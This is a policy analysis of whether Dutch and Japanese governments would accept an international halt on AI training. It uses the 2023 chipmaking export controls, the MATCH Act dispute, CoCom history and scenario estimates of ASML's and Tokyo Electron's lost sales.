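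On 26 November Sjoerdsma told members of parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". Parliament backed him, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act as Dutch Parliament rallies* (2026). DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML* reports that the cabinet was also seeking help in Brussels. Other EU governments expressed support on 30 November.

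The EU could back that support with trade measures. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation adopted in 2023, allows it to answer economic pressure on a member state with tariffs or other trade restrictions. If Washington believed the EU would use it, the US would have more reason not to impose American controls on ASML. But other member states would share the losses from a trade dispute over one Dutch company's sales to China, and a statement of support does not commit them to accepting those losses.

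The Dutch parliament then wrote directly to Congress, arguing that Washington risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had similarly said in October that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is plausible for immersion machines, because the carve-out has given Chinese factories little reason to try SMEE's machines.

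Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own appeal to Congress on 5 December. Two days later, The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reported that Sjoerdsma was making an urgent trip to Washington that week in a last attempt to stop the bill.

All this is a much bigger effort than anything the Dutch did publicly in 2023, but Schreinemacher was just as defiant in January of that year, shortly before the Netherlands agreed to a narrower version of what Washington wanted. Sjoerdsma's refusal to be dictated to still leaves him free to do the same.

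### Japan's public silence

The Japanese government has said very little in public about the MATCH Act, although the bill would apply to Japan as much as to the Netherlands. It has done nothing comparable to the Dutch government's speeches, parliamentary letter and ministerial trips. Neither Tokyo Electron nor Nikon has made a prominent public statement comparable to Dassen's criticism.

Japan's silence is not reliable evidence of consent. Japan was noncommittal in public just after agreeing to the 2023 understanding, and it was quiet again in 2024, when it was reluctant to agree and worried about Chinese retaliation.

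Tokyo has several reasons to keep quiet now. It is already in a dispute with Beijing over Taiwan, and endorsing the bill could bring more Chinese export bans. Opposing it openly could annoy Washington at a time when Japan is unsure of American support. The Dutch are already arguing against the bill, and any delay or exemption they won would benefit Japan without Tokyo having to ask for it.

The timing of Japan's next export rules will be better evidence of its motives than its statements. If METI drafts controls on servicing or on particular Chinese factories before an American deadline forces it to, that would suggest some agreement with the bill's aims. If it waits until the last weeks, the deadline is the better explanation for the new controls.

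### Cost or sovereignty

Dutch ministers object both to the sales ASML would lose and to an American law deciding what a Dutch company may export. The MATCH Act raises both objections, so their statements about it don't show which matters more. Earlier cases help separate the two because they differed in cost and in which country's law applied.

| | Small loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Dutch rule** | Older immersion machines and inspection tools, 2024–2025: adopted | General ban on servicing: not adopted |
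| **American rule on Dutch machines** | Older immersion machines, October 2023: tolerated | MATCH Act: opposed |

The Dutch tolerated the American rule of October 2023, which overrode them but affected only a handful of Chinese factories, and did not answer it with anything like the campaign of 2026. They also held back from a general ban on servicing, even though it would have been their own rule. In these cases, the size of the loss predicts the Dutch response better than whose law applied.

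There are only four cases, and they differ in other ways. The 2023 rule was an executive decision that a later administration could reverse, while the MATCH Act would be a statute. The Dutch government may also have tolerated one intrusion and decided not to accept another. In September 2024 it took over licensing for the older immersion machines, though this made little difference to ASML's sales, which suggests that it does care who decides.

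The Dutch probably object to both the cost and the loss of sovereignty, but the cost probably determines how strongly they resist. Sovereignty is also the more convenient public argument, because a minister who defends a country's right to set its own rules will find more allies in Brussels than one who defends a company's sales to China.

Changes to the final bill could show whether the Dutch government objects mainly because of sovereignty or cost. If Congress removed the American controls and asked the Netherlands to adopt the same restrictions, a government worried mainly about sovereignty should become much more willing to agree. If Congress kept American jurisdiction but let ASML go on selling and servicing its older machines, a government worried mainly about cost should lose interest in opposing the bill. The reported softening of the servicing rules is a small step in the second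 direction, and Sjoerdsma still went to Washington afterwards. But most of the sales at risk come from new machines, so his trip doesn't show which motive is stronger. The full exemption Jetten wants wouldn't show this either, because it would remove both objections at once.

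## How the cost of a training halt would compare

The 2023 rules probably cost ASML between 1% and 3% of its sales in 2024, and China's retaliation probably cost the Netherlands and Japan together tens of millions of euros. A training halt would probably cost the toolmakers far more in sales, though China would have less reason to retaliate if it had joined. The lost sales would depend mainly on whether the agreement limits only model training or also AI chip production.

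### What published proposals would do to chipmaking

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would postpone AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades.

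The draft treaty bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Developers had trained 50 to 100 models above that level by mid-2025, so the ban would stop much existing work as well as the next generation of models. Developers could keep running the models they had, and the treaty's technical body could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Several other provisions concern chips and the machines that make them:

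- Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track them. Otherwise production would stop.
- An executive council, initially just the United States and China, could cap the yearly output of AI chips. The cap would leave room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion".
- Both council members would have to approve any sale of equipment for making AI chips, even between countries that had joined.
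- Governments would monitor or forbid research into better ways of making AI chips.

The approval rule could be the hardest part for the Netherlands to accept. The draft lets members trade freely in equipment for other advanced chips, but a factory can use the same EUV machine to make phone processors and AI chips. The draft also leaves the full list of equipment to a later annex. If the rule is read broadly, ASML would need Beijing's consent to sell an EUV machine to South Korea.

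Taiwan is a further complication, because the draft treaty would by default deny sales to buyers outside it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the treaty's obligations without signing, as it has done with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

The research rule would affect sales more slowly. Chipmakers buy ASML's newest machines partly to make denser chips, so a freeze on manufacturing research would remove one of their reasons to order.

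Other proposals cover a wider range of measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists options from a limit on the number of chips per factory to factory shutdowns that inspectors would verify with satellite images and electricity readings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) includes a stop to all new chip production as a worst case, but describes this as unlikely because AI chips come from so few companies that inspectors could track each one. Scher and colleagues discuss a ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring and anti-smuggling controls proved infeasible.

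### A halt on training alone

A narrower agreement could ban large training runs and leave chipmaking alone. Toolmakers would then lose only the orders that depend on training, but the first year or so could still be bad for them.

Suppose 40% of the world's AI chips train models or support experiments, and the other 60% run finished models for users. Both figures are assumptions. When the halt began, owners could switch the training chips to running models, which would raise the capacity for that work by two-thirds. If demand for running models grew by 50% a year, it would absorb the extra capacity in

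ln(100 ÷ 60) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 1.26 years,

or about 15 months. Developers would need few new chips in that time. Chipmakers might keep ordering machines anyway, since they have to order well before they need them, but some would probably wait.

The growth rate is the least certain part of this calculation. Demand for running models might level off if developers could no longer offer better ones, or it might keep growing for years as businesses found more uses for existing models.

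### Why a cap on chips would hit toolmakers harder

A limit on chip output would affect toolmakers more than chipmakers, because a chipmaker buys most of its machines to expand. Suppose a company makes 100,000 AI chips a month and plans to grow by 30% a year. It needs machines for another 30,000 chips a month. If a treaty limits growth to 5%, the company needs machines for only 5,000 more. It still sells more chips than the year before, but its orders for new machines fall by five-sixths.

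ASML could therefore lose most of its AI-related machine orders even if the cap in the draft were fairly generous to companies that use AI. A ban on new AI chips would reduce ASML's orders further, because chipmakers could convert some of their idle production lines to other chips and would need fewer new machines for those chips too.

### Losing one market and losing demand everywhere

Under the 2023 rules, ASML could offer a withheld machine to another buyer. Ten immersion machines at €85 million each are worth €850 million. If ASML can sell nine of them elsewhere, as it might during the present shortage, it loses €85 million. If a global halt has left the other buyers with no use for them, it loses €850 million.

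A halt would most affect the customers that replaced China in ASML's order book. In the first quarter of 2026, South Korea bought 45% of ASML's machines by value, Taiwan 23% and the United States 12%, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*. EUV machines made up 66% of the total. ASML's managers expected machine sales for memory chips to grow by more than 75% in 2026 and those for advanced logic by more than 25%, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). They attributed much of this demand to AI.

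A simple break-even calculation compares the two kinds of loss. If China accounts for a share *s* of a company's sales, losing China costs as much as losing a fraction *f* of sales everywhere else, where

**f = s ÷ (1 − s)**

Quell reports a China share of around 20% for 2026, so *f* is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 25%. On forecast sales of about €44.5 billion, ASML would lose €8.9 billion if it lost either China or 25% of its other sales. The AI boom has made ASML less dependent on China and more exposed to a halt. In 2024, when China's share was 36%, ASML would have had to lose 56% of its other sales to match the loss of China.

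### Three scenarios for ASML

The scenarios start from ASML's expected sales in 2026. Servicing and upgrades brought in about €5.25 billion in the first half, according to ASML, and €3.29 billion in the third quarter. If they bring in €3.5 billion in the fourth quarter, they will come to about €12 billion for the year. That leaves €32.5 billion in machine sales, about €7.5 billion to China and €25 billion to the rest of the world.

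In the second quarter, 51% of ASML's machine sales were for making logic chips and 49% were for memory. Applying that split to sales outside China gives €12.75 billion for logic and €12.25 billion for memory. Chinese buyers mainly use the machines to make older kinds of logic chips, so memory's share elsewhere is probably higher than 49%, but this changes the results very little.

The figures do not separate AI chips from others, so the scenarios use assumed AI shares of 50% for logic orders and 60% for memory orders. CSIS cites a forecast that data centres will account for 70% of memory chip demand in 2026, but data centres also do work unrelated to AI. On these assumptions, AI accounts for about €13.7 billion of ASML's machine orders outside China.

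The percentages in the first three rows of the table are also assumptions. The 30% in the first scenario is based on the assumptions that training accounts for 40% of AI-related orders and that permitted training preserves a quarter of the training orders. It describes a typical year after developers have absorbed the surplus chips. All three scenarios leave sales to China unchanged.

| | Training halt only | Halt with a cap on AI chips | Halt with a ban on new AI chips |
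|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related machine orders lost | 30% | 80% | All |
| Other machine orders lost | None | None | Half |
| Servicing and upgrades lost | None | 10% | 25% |
| **Sales lost in a year** | **€4.1 billion** | **€12.0 billion** | **€22.0 billion** |
| Share of ASML's 2026 sales | 9% | 27% | 49% |
| Compared with losing China | About half | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| Lost sales relative to Dutch GDP | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

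In the middle scenario, for example, ASML loses about €11.0 billion in machine orders (80% of €13.7 billion) and €1.1 billion in servicing and upgrades (10% of the €10.6 billion it earns from them outside China).

A halt on training alone would cost ASML several times what it lost under the 2023 rules, but less than losing the Chinese market. A cap on AI chips would probably cost more than losing that market, though this depends on AI's share of machine orders outside China. If that share were only 40%, the cap would cost ASML €9.1 billion, almost the same as losing the Chinese market.

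The middle scenario would leave ASML with sales of about €32.5 billion, roughly the same as in 2025, when it was highly profitable. Investors and employees would still experience this as a deep slump because they now expect growth. If AI-related machine orders outside China grew by 30% in both 2027 and 2028, in line with ASML's expansion plans, they would reach about €23 billion in 2028. A cap that removed 80% of them would then cost ASML €18.6 billion.

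Profit would fall faster than sales, because ASML would still have to pay for research and administration. ASML (2026) reported an operating profit of €3.5 billion on sales of €9.3 billion in the second quarter. If sales had been 27% lower, with gross margin and other costs unchanged, operating profit would have been 39% lower. With sales down 49%, it would have been about 72% lower. The gross margin would probably shrink too, since ASML would spread the cost of its factories over fewer machines.

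The comparison with GDP assumes a Dutch economy of about €1.2 trillion. This comparison overstates the country's direct loss because ASML buys many of its parts abroad. If half of each lost euro would have been Dutch income, the direct loss would be about 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.9% of GDP in the three scenarios. These figures leave out ASM International, Dutch suppliers' sales to other customers and any fall in share prices.

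### Tokyo Electron and Japan

Tokyo Electron's break-even point is higher because it depends more on China. In early 2026 it reported that 27% of its sales came from China. At that share, losing China would cost as much as losing 37% of its sales elsewhere.

TrendForce reported in 2025 that Tokyo Electron expected AI to drive 40% of its sales by its 2026 financial year. If that share is right, and all of those sales are outside China, they made up about ¥980 billion of the company's ¥2,443.5 billion in the year to March 2026. The same cuts in AI-related and other orders, with no separate allowance for servicing, give these results:

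| | Sales lost in a year | Share of sales | Relative to Japanese GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt only | ¥290 billion | 12% | 0.04% |
| Halt with a cap on AI chips | ¥780 billion | 32% | 0.12% |
| Halt with a ban on new AI chips | ¥1.38 trillion | 56% | 0.21% |

Losing the Chinese market would cost about ¥660 billion, so a cap on AI chips would again cost somewhat more. The GDP column is based on a Japanese economy of about ¥650 trillion. These estimates are rougher than those for ASML because they rely on an expected AI share and one quarter's figure for China.

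Tokyo Electron matters much less to Japan's economy than ASML does to the Dutch economy. But Japan has several other large toolmakers, and a halt could also deprive Rapidus, Japan's state-backed chipmaker, of customers just as it was starting production. The 2023 rules did not threaten Rapidus in this way. A calculation based only on toolmakers leaves out this risk and therefore understates L for Japan.

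### What would soften the loss

Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, so developers would need regular replacements just to keep running existing models. CSIS notes that both training and running models use high-bandwidth memory, so some memory orders should continue under a training-only halt. Verification could also increase demand for new chips if inspectors came to rely on monitoring features built into them, because owners would then have a reason to replace older ones.

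Servicing revenue would hold up better than machine sales. But part of its recent growth came from upgrades that increase the output of existing machines, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). Customers would buy fewer upgrades under a cap on chips.

The order backlog could delay the fall. By July 2026, ASML had almost enough orders to fill its EUV capacity for 2027 and many orders for 2028, according to StatementDog. A government could use that time to phase in the halt, much as the Dutch government allowed deliveries until the end of 2023. But a backlog is not guaranteed income. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that customers can still change their forecasts before delivery. ASML lists cancelled and postponed orders among its risks, and in June 2026 it held €11.7 billion of inventory that would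 be hard to sell if orders stopped.

CSIS describes a memory shortage that pushed prices up by about 90% in early 2026, so makers of phones and computers might also buy some of the memory that AI developers no longer needed. These sales would help chipmakers keep their factories busy, but they would not necessarily help ASML, since falling memory prices would discourage chipmakers from building new factories.

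A global halt that included China would at least affect ASML's rivals too. Chinese toolmakers would have less demand to support their growth, and the draft's research limits would restrict their work on AI chipmaking. ASML could therefore expect to recover much of its business if the halt ended after a few years. It could expect to recover less if the halt lasted for decades, because engineers and suppliers would leave for other industries.

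### Retaliation with and without China

If China helped run a global halt, it would have little reason to punish the Netherlands or Japan for applying limits it had accepted itself. It could still retaliate over Taiwan or Nexperia, but those disputes are separate from a halt.

China might also ask for an end to the 2023 controls as a condition of joining. The draft would let members sell one another equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips, although it does not require governments to repeal their existing controls. ASML could recover some sales that way, but only a small part of the €12 billion it might lose under a cap.

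If China stayed out, the costs would be much higher. Under the draft, members would deny non-members equipment for AI chips by default, and would sell them equipment for other advanced chips only with the technical body's authorisation. ASML could lose up to €8.9 billion in China on top of its losses elsewhere. With a cap on AI chips, the total would be as much as €20.9 billion, or 47% of its sales. Beijing would also have a stronger motive to retaliate than it had in 2023.

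## What the precedent predicts about accepting a halt

People who cite 2023 as a reason to expect Dutch and Japanese consent to a training halt are relying on an inference like this:

1. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan accepted a cost to support a US-led policy on AI.
2. A global training halt would also be a US-led policy on AI.
3. Governments that accepted the cost of one such policy will accept the cost of another.
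4. So the Netherlands and Japan would accept the cost of a halt.

The conclusion follows if the three premises hold, but each needs qualifying.

### Testing the premises

The claim about 2023 is the strongest. Both governments accepted a cost, though ASML forecast no material effect. Calling the policy they supported an AI policy is somewhat inaccurate, because Washington wanted to slow Chinese AI, while Dutch and Japanese ministers defended their export control lists by citing the military uses of advanced chips. Neither government agreed to limit AI development at home.

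The decision was also easy to make, because neither parliament had to vote on it. Both parliaments would normally have to approve a halt agreed by treaty.

The second premise, that the United States would lead a halt, doesn't describe current American policy. In September 2026 President Trump convened top AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). CSIS says the administration is pursuing AI dominance, partly by exporting an American AI "stack". But in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked Washington for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have also urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

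The third premise, that willingness carries over from one policy to the next, has the least support. A government that agrees at a total cost of C shows only that

**V + A + P > C**

For the Netherlands in 2023, C was probably no more than about €1 billion a year, and ministers expected less. Dutch acceptance gives only a lower bound on the C they would have tolerated, since they might have accepted €5 billion or refused at €1.5 billion. That bound does not carry over to a halt, because V, A and P would also have different values.

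Later requests are better evidence of what happens when compliance costs more. A halt on training alone would cost ASML an estimated €4.1 billion a year, close to the bottom of the range of costs for the MATCH Act. Of the requests, the Act is the closest to a halt in cost, and the Dutch government has fought it hard.

### A loss that refusing would not prevent

The size of the loss matters less if the countries that do most of the training have already agreed to stop. If the United States and China agreed on a halt with a cap on AI chips, their developers would cancel most of the chip orders that create demand for ASML's machines, whether or not the Netherlands signed. Refusing could save the Dutch only the machine sales that depended on buyers outside the agreement.

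The acceptance condition should therefore count only the part of each term that the Dutch decision changes:

**L(own) + R < V(own) + A + P**

The estimated loss under a cap is €12.0 billion a year. If 85% of it followed from the American and Chinese decisions, L(own) would be

€12.0 billion × 0.15 = €1.8 billion,

about twice the middle estimate for the 2023 rules. The 85% is an assumption, but American and Chinese companies do nearly all of the largest training runs, so the true share is probably high.

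V shrinks in the same way, because the Netherlands would get most of the safety benefit without signing. Its signature would still be worth something, since a country outside the agreement could otherwise buy EUV machines from ASML, the only company that sells them, and build up its own chip supply.

As with the MATCH Act, a government worried about the loss has good reason to lobby against a halt before the large powers agree to it, but much less reason to stay out afterwards. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have much more reason to stay out of a halt without the United States, because most of the loss would then occur only if they withheld machines themselves.

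### Restraining a rival and restraining everyone

The 2023 rules restrained China without limiting what the Netherlands, Japan and their allies could build. The rules' security value came from widening the allies' lead over China. A halt would restrain allies and rivals alike, so the reason to accept it would have to be that it prevented accidents or misuse.

For Japan, the value of a halt (V) depends heavily on whether China takes part. A halt that included China would limit the AI systems available to every military, including China's. If China stayed out, Japan would be helping its main rival catch up with the United States, which protects Japan, and V could be negative. The Dutch government worries less about China militarily, but since 2020 its export control policy has aimed partly to avoid strategic dependence and preserve technological leadership. A halt would stop the Netherlands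 from falling further behind American and Chinese AI developers, but it would also hold back ASML, which accounts for most of the leadership the policy protects.

The security value of a halt could still be very large if ministers took the risk seriously. If the halt included a cap on AI chips, the estimated direct loss to the Netherlands would be about 0.5% of GDP a year. If ministers feared an AI disaster that would cost the country a full year's GDP, the halt would break even by reducing the chance of that disaster by half a percentage point a year. A halt on training alone, with a loss of 0.2% of GDP, would need to reduce it by only 0.2 points. Nobody knows how much a halt would reduce the risk, but even a modest belief in a serious danger could justify the loss. Neither government had such a strong reason to act in 2023.

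A halt that included China would ease two worries from 2023, backfilling and retaliation. But a government would also have to tell its own researchers and companies to stop, which the 2023 rules did not require.

### Who could compensate the losers

Nobody compensated an ally for lost sales in 2023, when the losses were small enough to ignore. A halt would make compensation more important and much harder to afford. A cap on AI chips would cut ASML's sales by an estimated 27%. If every toolmaker lost the same share, replacing those sales would cost about $37 billion a year at the market's 2025 size. Replacing only the lost profits would cost less, but chip designers and AI developers would ask for help too. Many of them are American, and Congress would probably not compensate ASML before Nvidia.

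Cheaper assurances are more plausible. Washington could promise to impose the same limits on Applied Materials and Lam Research, phase in any cap over several years, or exempt Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from other American controls. An exemption from the MATCH Act could be worth several billion euros a year to ASML if it still had customers in China under the halt. None of these would cover the whole loss, but they could matter when L(own) was already fairly small.

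### Whether Washington would press

In 2022 the US government asked American toolmakers to give up part of one market before asking its allies to do the same. A halt would cut into the main business of American AI developers and chip designers, so Washington would have to impose a much larger loss at home than any it asked of The Hague or Tokyo. It would then be very hard to accuse the president of using security as an excuse to help American companies, a suspicion ASML's chief executive has voiced about current US pressure.

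Before leading a halt, Washington would also have to be convinced that the danger was serious, and its reasons would probably alarm other governments too. This matters for forecasting because V would then be higher for US allies than it is now.

The United States already has tools to pressure its allies. A foreign direct product rule could restrict ASML's sales to factories outside the halt, much as it can restrict sales to China. CSIS also sees a risk that allies will expect the United States to impose tariffs or withhold weapons and intelligence if they don't comply with its export controls. But CSIS reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many staff, including people who negotiated earlier agreements, and has cut back its contact with foreign governments.

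If Washington opposed a halt, the penalty would move to the other side of the condition:

**L + R + P < V + A**

P is now the penalty for joining a halt against American wishes, so the dependence that helped secure Dutch and Japanese agreement in 2023 would become a reason to refuse.

### How the sample was chosen

The Netherlands and Japan are in the sample because they agreed, and studying only governments that agreed makes agreement look more common than it is. Their 2023 decisions were also in some respects one joint decision, because both governments were responding to the United States at the same time and neither wanted to restrict immersion lithography machines while the other kept selling them.

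Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for very small samples, shows how little this supports. After s successes in n trials, the rule puts the chance of another success at

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, two agreements out of two requests give a 75% chance that the next country asked will agree. The chance falls to 60% if South Korea counts as a refusal, and to 50% if the Dutch and Japanese agreements also count as a single decision. These estimates apply only to requests that resemble the one made in 2023.

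### South Korea

South Korea did not join the January 2023 understanding or publish a matching list that year. CSIS lists it with Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan as places that hold chokepoints in the chip supply chain. South Korea had some of the legal powers it needed, including the authority to restrict particular foreign customers, so a lack of legal powers does not fully explain why it stayed out.

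South Korea's chipmakers had an unusual amount to lose. Samsung made roughly 40% of its flash memory (long-term storage) in Xi'an, and SK Hynix made a similar share of its DRAM (working memory) in Wuxi. Both needed American permission to keep equipping those factories, so Seoul had more reason to ask Washington for exemptions than to help enforce the controls. China had also punished South Korean retailers and tourism companies in 2016 and 2017, after Seoul agreed to host an American missile defence system.

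The United States reportedly asked South Korea for something close to the ban on backfilling. In April 2023 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the White House had asked the South Korean government to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from replacing the sales of Micron, an American memory maker, if China banned its chips. China restricted Micron's sales the next month, and South Korean officials said publicly that the decision was up to the companies. In December 2024 the United States left South Korea off the list of countries exempt from its new rule on foreign chipmaking tools.

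A year before the understanding, South Korea had responded very differently to an American request. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, South Korea agreed to match American export controls on Russia, and within about a week the United States exempted it from the related foreign direct product rule. Less than 2% of South Korea's exports went to Russia.

These episodes support the pattern in the Dutch record, where the size of the loss predicts the government's response fairly well. They also show that an ally can decline an American request and suffer only a limited penalty. But South Korea is an ambiguous example of refusal. Its toolmakers were small and made no lithography machines that could replace ASML's, so Washington had less reason to insist.

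South Korea would matter much more in a halt. Samsung and SK Hynix supply most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and South Korea was ASML's largest market in early 2026. A cap on AI chips would need South Korea's agreement as well as that of the Netherlands and Japan, which accepted the US export controls in 2023.

### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

The Netherlands and Japan also took part in a much longer US-led restriction. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was an informal group of mostly NATO countries that limited strategic exports to the Soviet bloc and China. The Netherlands was a founding member around 1950, and Japan joined in 1952. The members kept common lists of controlled goods and made decisions unanimously, without a treaty. The group lasted until 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

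The United States backed the system with a 1951 law that allowed it to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents generally granted exceptions. The allies also resisted when controls cost them too much. In 1957 Britain abandoned rules that had treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union, and Japan soon did the same.

American pressure failed outright in 1982, when Washington tried to block a Soviet gas pipeline by extending its export rules to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its goods anyway. Other European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and Washington withdrew the rules that November.

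CoCom shows that both countries can tolerate export restrictions for decades, which is encouraging for a long halt. The 2023 rules are too recent to show this. However, trade with the Soviet bloc was a small part of their economies, and CoCom's restrictions, like the 2023 rules, were aimed at a rival. The 1982 dispute also suggests that allies resist an American rule more successfully when several of them act together.

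The best-known breach took place between 1982 and 1984, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, supplied the Soviet Union with large milling machines for making submarine propellers. The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg provided their computer controls. The machines cost roughly $17 million. The exporters had described them in licence papers as simpler models that CoCom allowed. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported the breach in 1985, but it became a public scandal only in 1987.

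American officials claimed the machines had helped Soviet submarines run more quietly, though the submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from both companies. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five. The final American sanctions, passed in 1988, were narrower, barring imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barring the US government from buying from the parent companies.

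The Toshiba affair is better evidence about P than the original decision to join CoCom. Access to the American market was worth far more to Toshiba than the Soviet sale, and Japan tightened enforcement within months. The United States punished a Japanese company severely enough to change Japanese law, which makes later American threats more credible.

A government can accept a restriction without making its companies obey it, so Dutch and Japanese acceptance of the chip controls in 2023 doesn't show that companies in either country would comply with a halt. Japan was a member of CoCom when one of its companies made an illegal sale, which came to light only because someone reported it. A single hidden training run could damage a halt more than that sale damaged CoCom, so Dutch or Japanese agreement to a halt would mean little without inspections.

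### What the two governments say about AI limits now

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that mainly promotes the technology. It lets the government investigate problems and offer guidance and advice, but not impose penalties. On 11 November 2026, a government working group discussed a much stronger version. Under it, companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures and report to the government, which could issue orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). By 27 November, the government was planning to add penalties to the law, according to the headline of *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

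Japan is also trying to build more AI. The headline of *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) states its ambition to rank behind only the US and China. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reports that the government has begun discussing removing rules that hinder AI and autonomous driving, with recommendations due around May 2027. A country that wants to catch up might accept a ceiling well above its own models, but a permanent halt at today's level would frustrate that ambition.

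Japan's diplomacy stresses cooperation on security risks. A draft of its AI plan in June called for more work with foreign agencies and developers, with cyberattacks a particular concern, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In October the G7's digital ministers, including Japan's, discussed the safety of the most advanced models. The chair's statement left open the option of creating a high-level expert group, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

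The Netherlands regulates advanced models mainly through the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The draft treaty described earlier would prohibit models at a tenth of the threshold at which EU law starts to require extra safety work.

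The Dutch government has gone further in its diplomacy. In September 2026, Prime Minister Rob Jetten signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), alongside leaders and ministers from 20 other countries and the head of the European Commission. It calls for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A halt would need all of this, but the signatories did not say that training should stop at any threshold. The United States, China and Japan had not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

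The Netherlands also signed the Paris Call of 9 November, a declaration on AI safety by governments and companies. Sources disagree about Japan:

- The list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that day, includes the Netherlands but not Japan. It notes that the text was still open to new signatories.
- The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, includes both countries and adds Britain and Sierra Leone.
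- Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, wrote on 11 November that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had not signed.

Japan probably did sign, because the Dutch government's list came out after the Canadian one, which Ziegler may have relied on. Confirmation from the Japanese government would settle the question.

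Takaichi told the meeting that cyberattacks and loss of control were new security challenges, and she called for international cooperation while also wanting to promote innovation, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also said Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon.

The declaration commits developers to mechanisms that can shut models down, including during training. That is the closest either government has come to endorsing a limit on training, but the declaration only requires companies to be able to stop and sets no level at which they must. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak.

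On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and on ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government appears to have answered him publicly by early December, though in September the Dutch had already backed much of what he proposed. Guterres did not ask for a halt, so agreeing with him would not commit a government to one.

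### The best case for optimism and the best case against using the precedent

The precedent is most encouraging about how an agreement might work. The Netherlands and Japan accepted the 2023 agreement without direct compensation. The United States had acted first, competitors had to stop as well, and the rules had carve-outs and long lead times. A halt agreed by the United States and China could have all of these features. It would bind competitors more completely than the 2023 rules did, and the Netherlands and Japan would bear much of the loss even if they refused to join. Both governments also already know how to license exports of chipmaking machines.

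A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the 2023 agreement is evidence of willingness to accept a halt. One kind of government might support Washington even when that requires a large sacrifice, while another might do so only when the sacrifice is small. Both kinds would have agreed in 2023, so someone who thought the two equally likely should still think so after learning that the Dutch agreed.

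The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act is more informative. Suppose the first kind of government would campaign that hard with a probability of 20%, and the second with a probability of 90%. Starting from even odds, the chance that the Dutch government is the first kind becomes

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%.

The probabilities are invented, but the reasoning holds for any numbers that make the campaign more likely from the second kind than from the first. A halt would also restrain every country that joined it, while the chip controls restrict one rival. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a closer precedent in that respect because it restrained all its parties.

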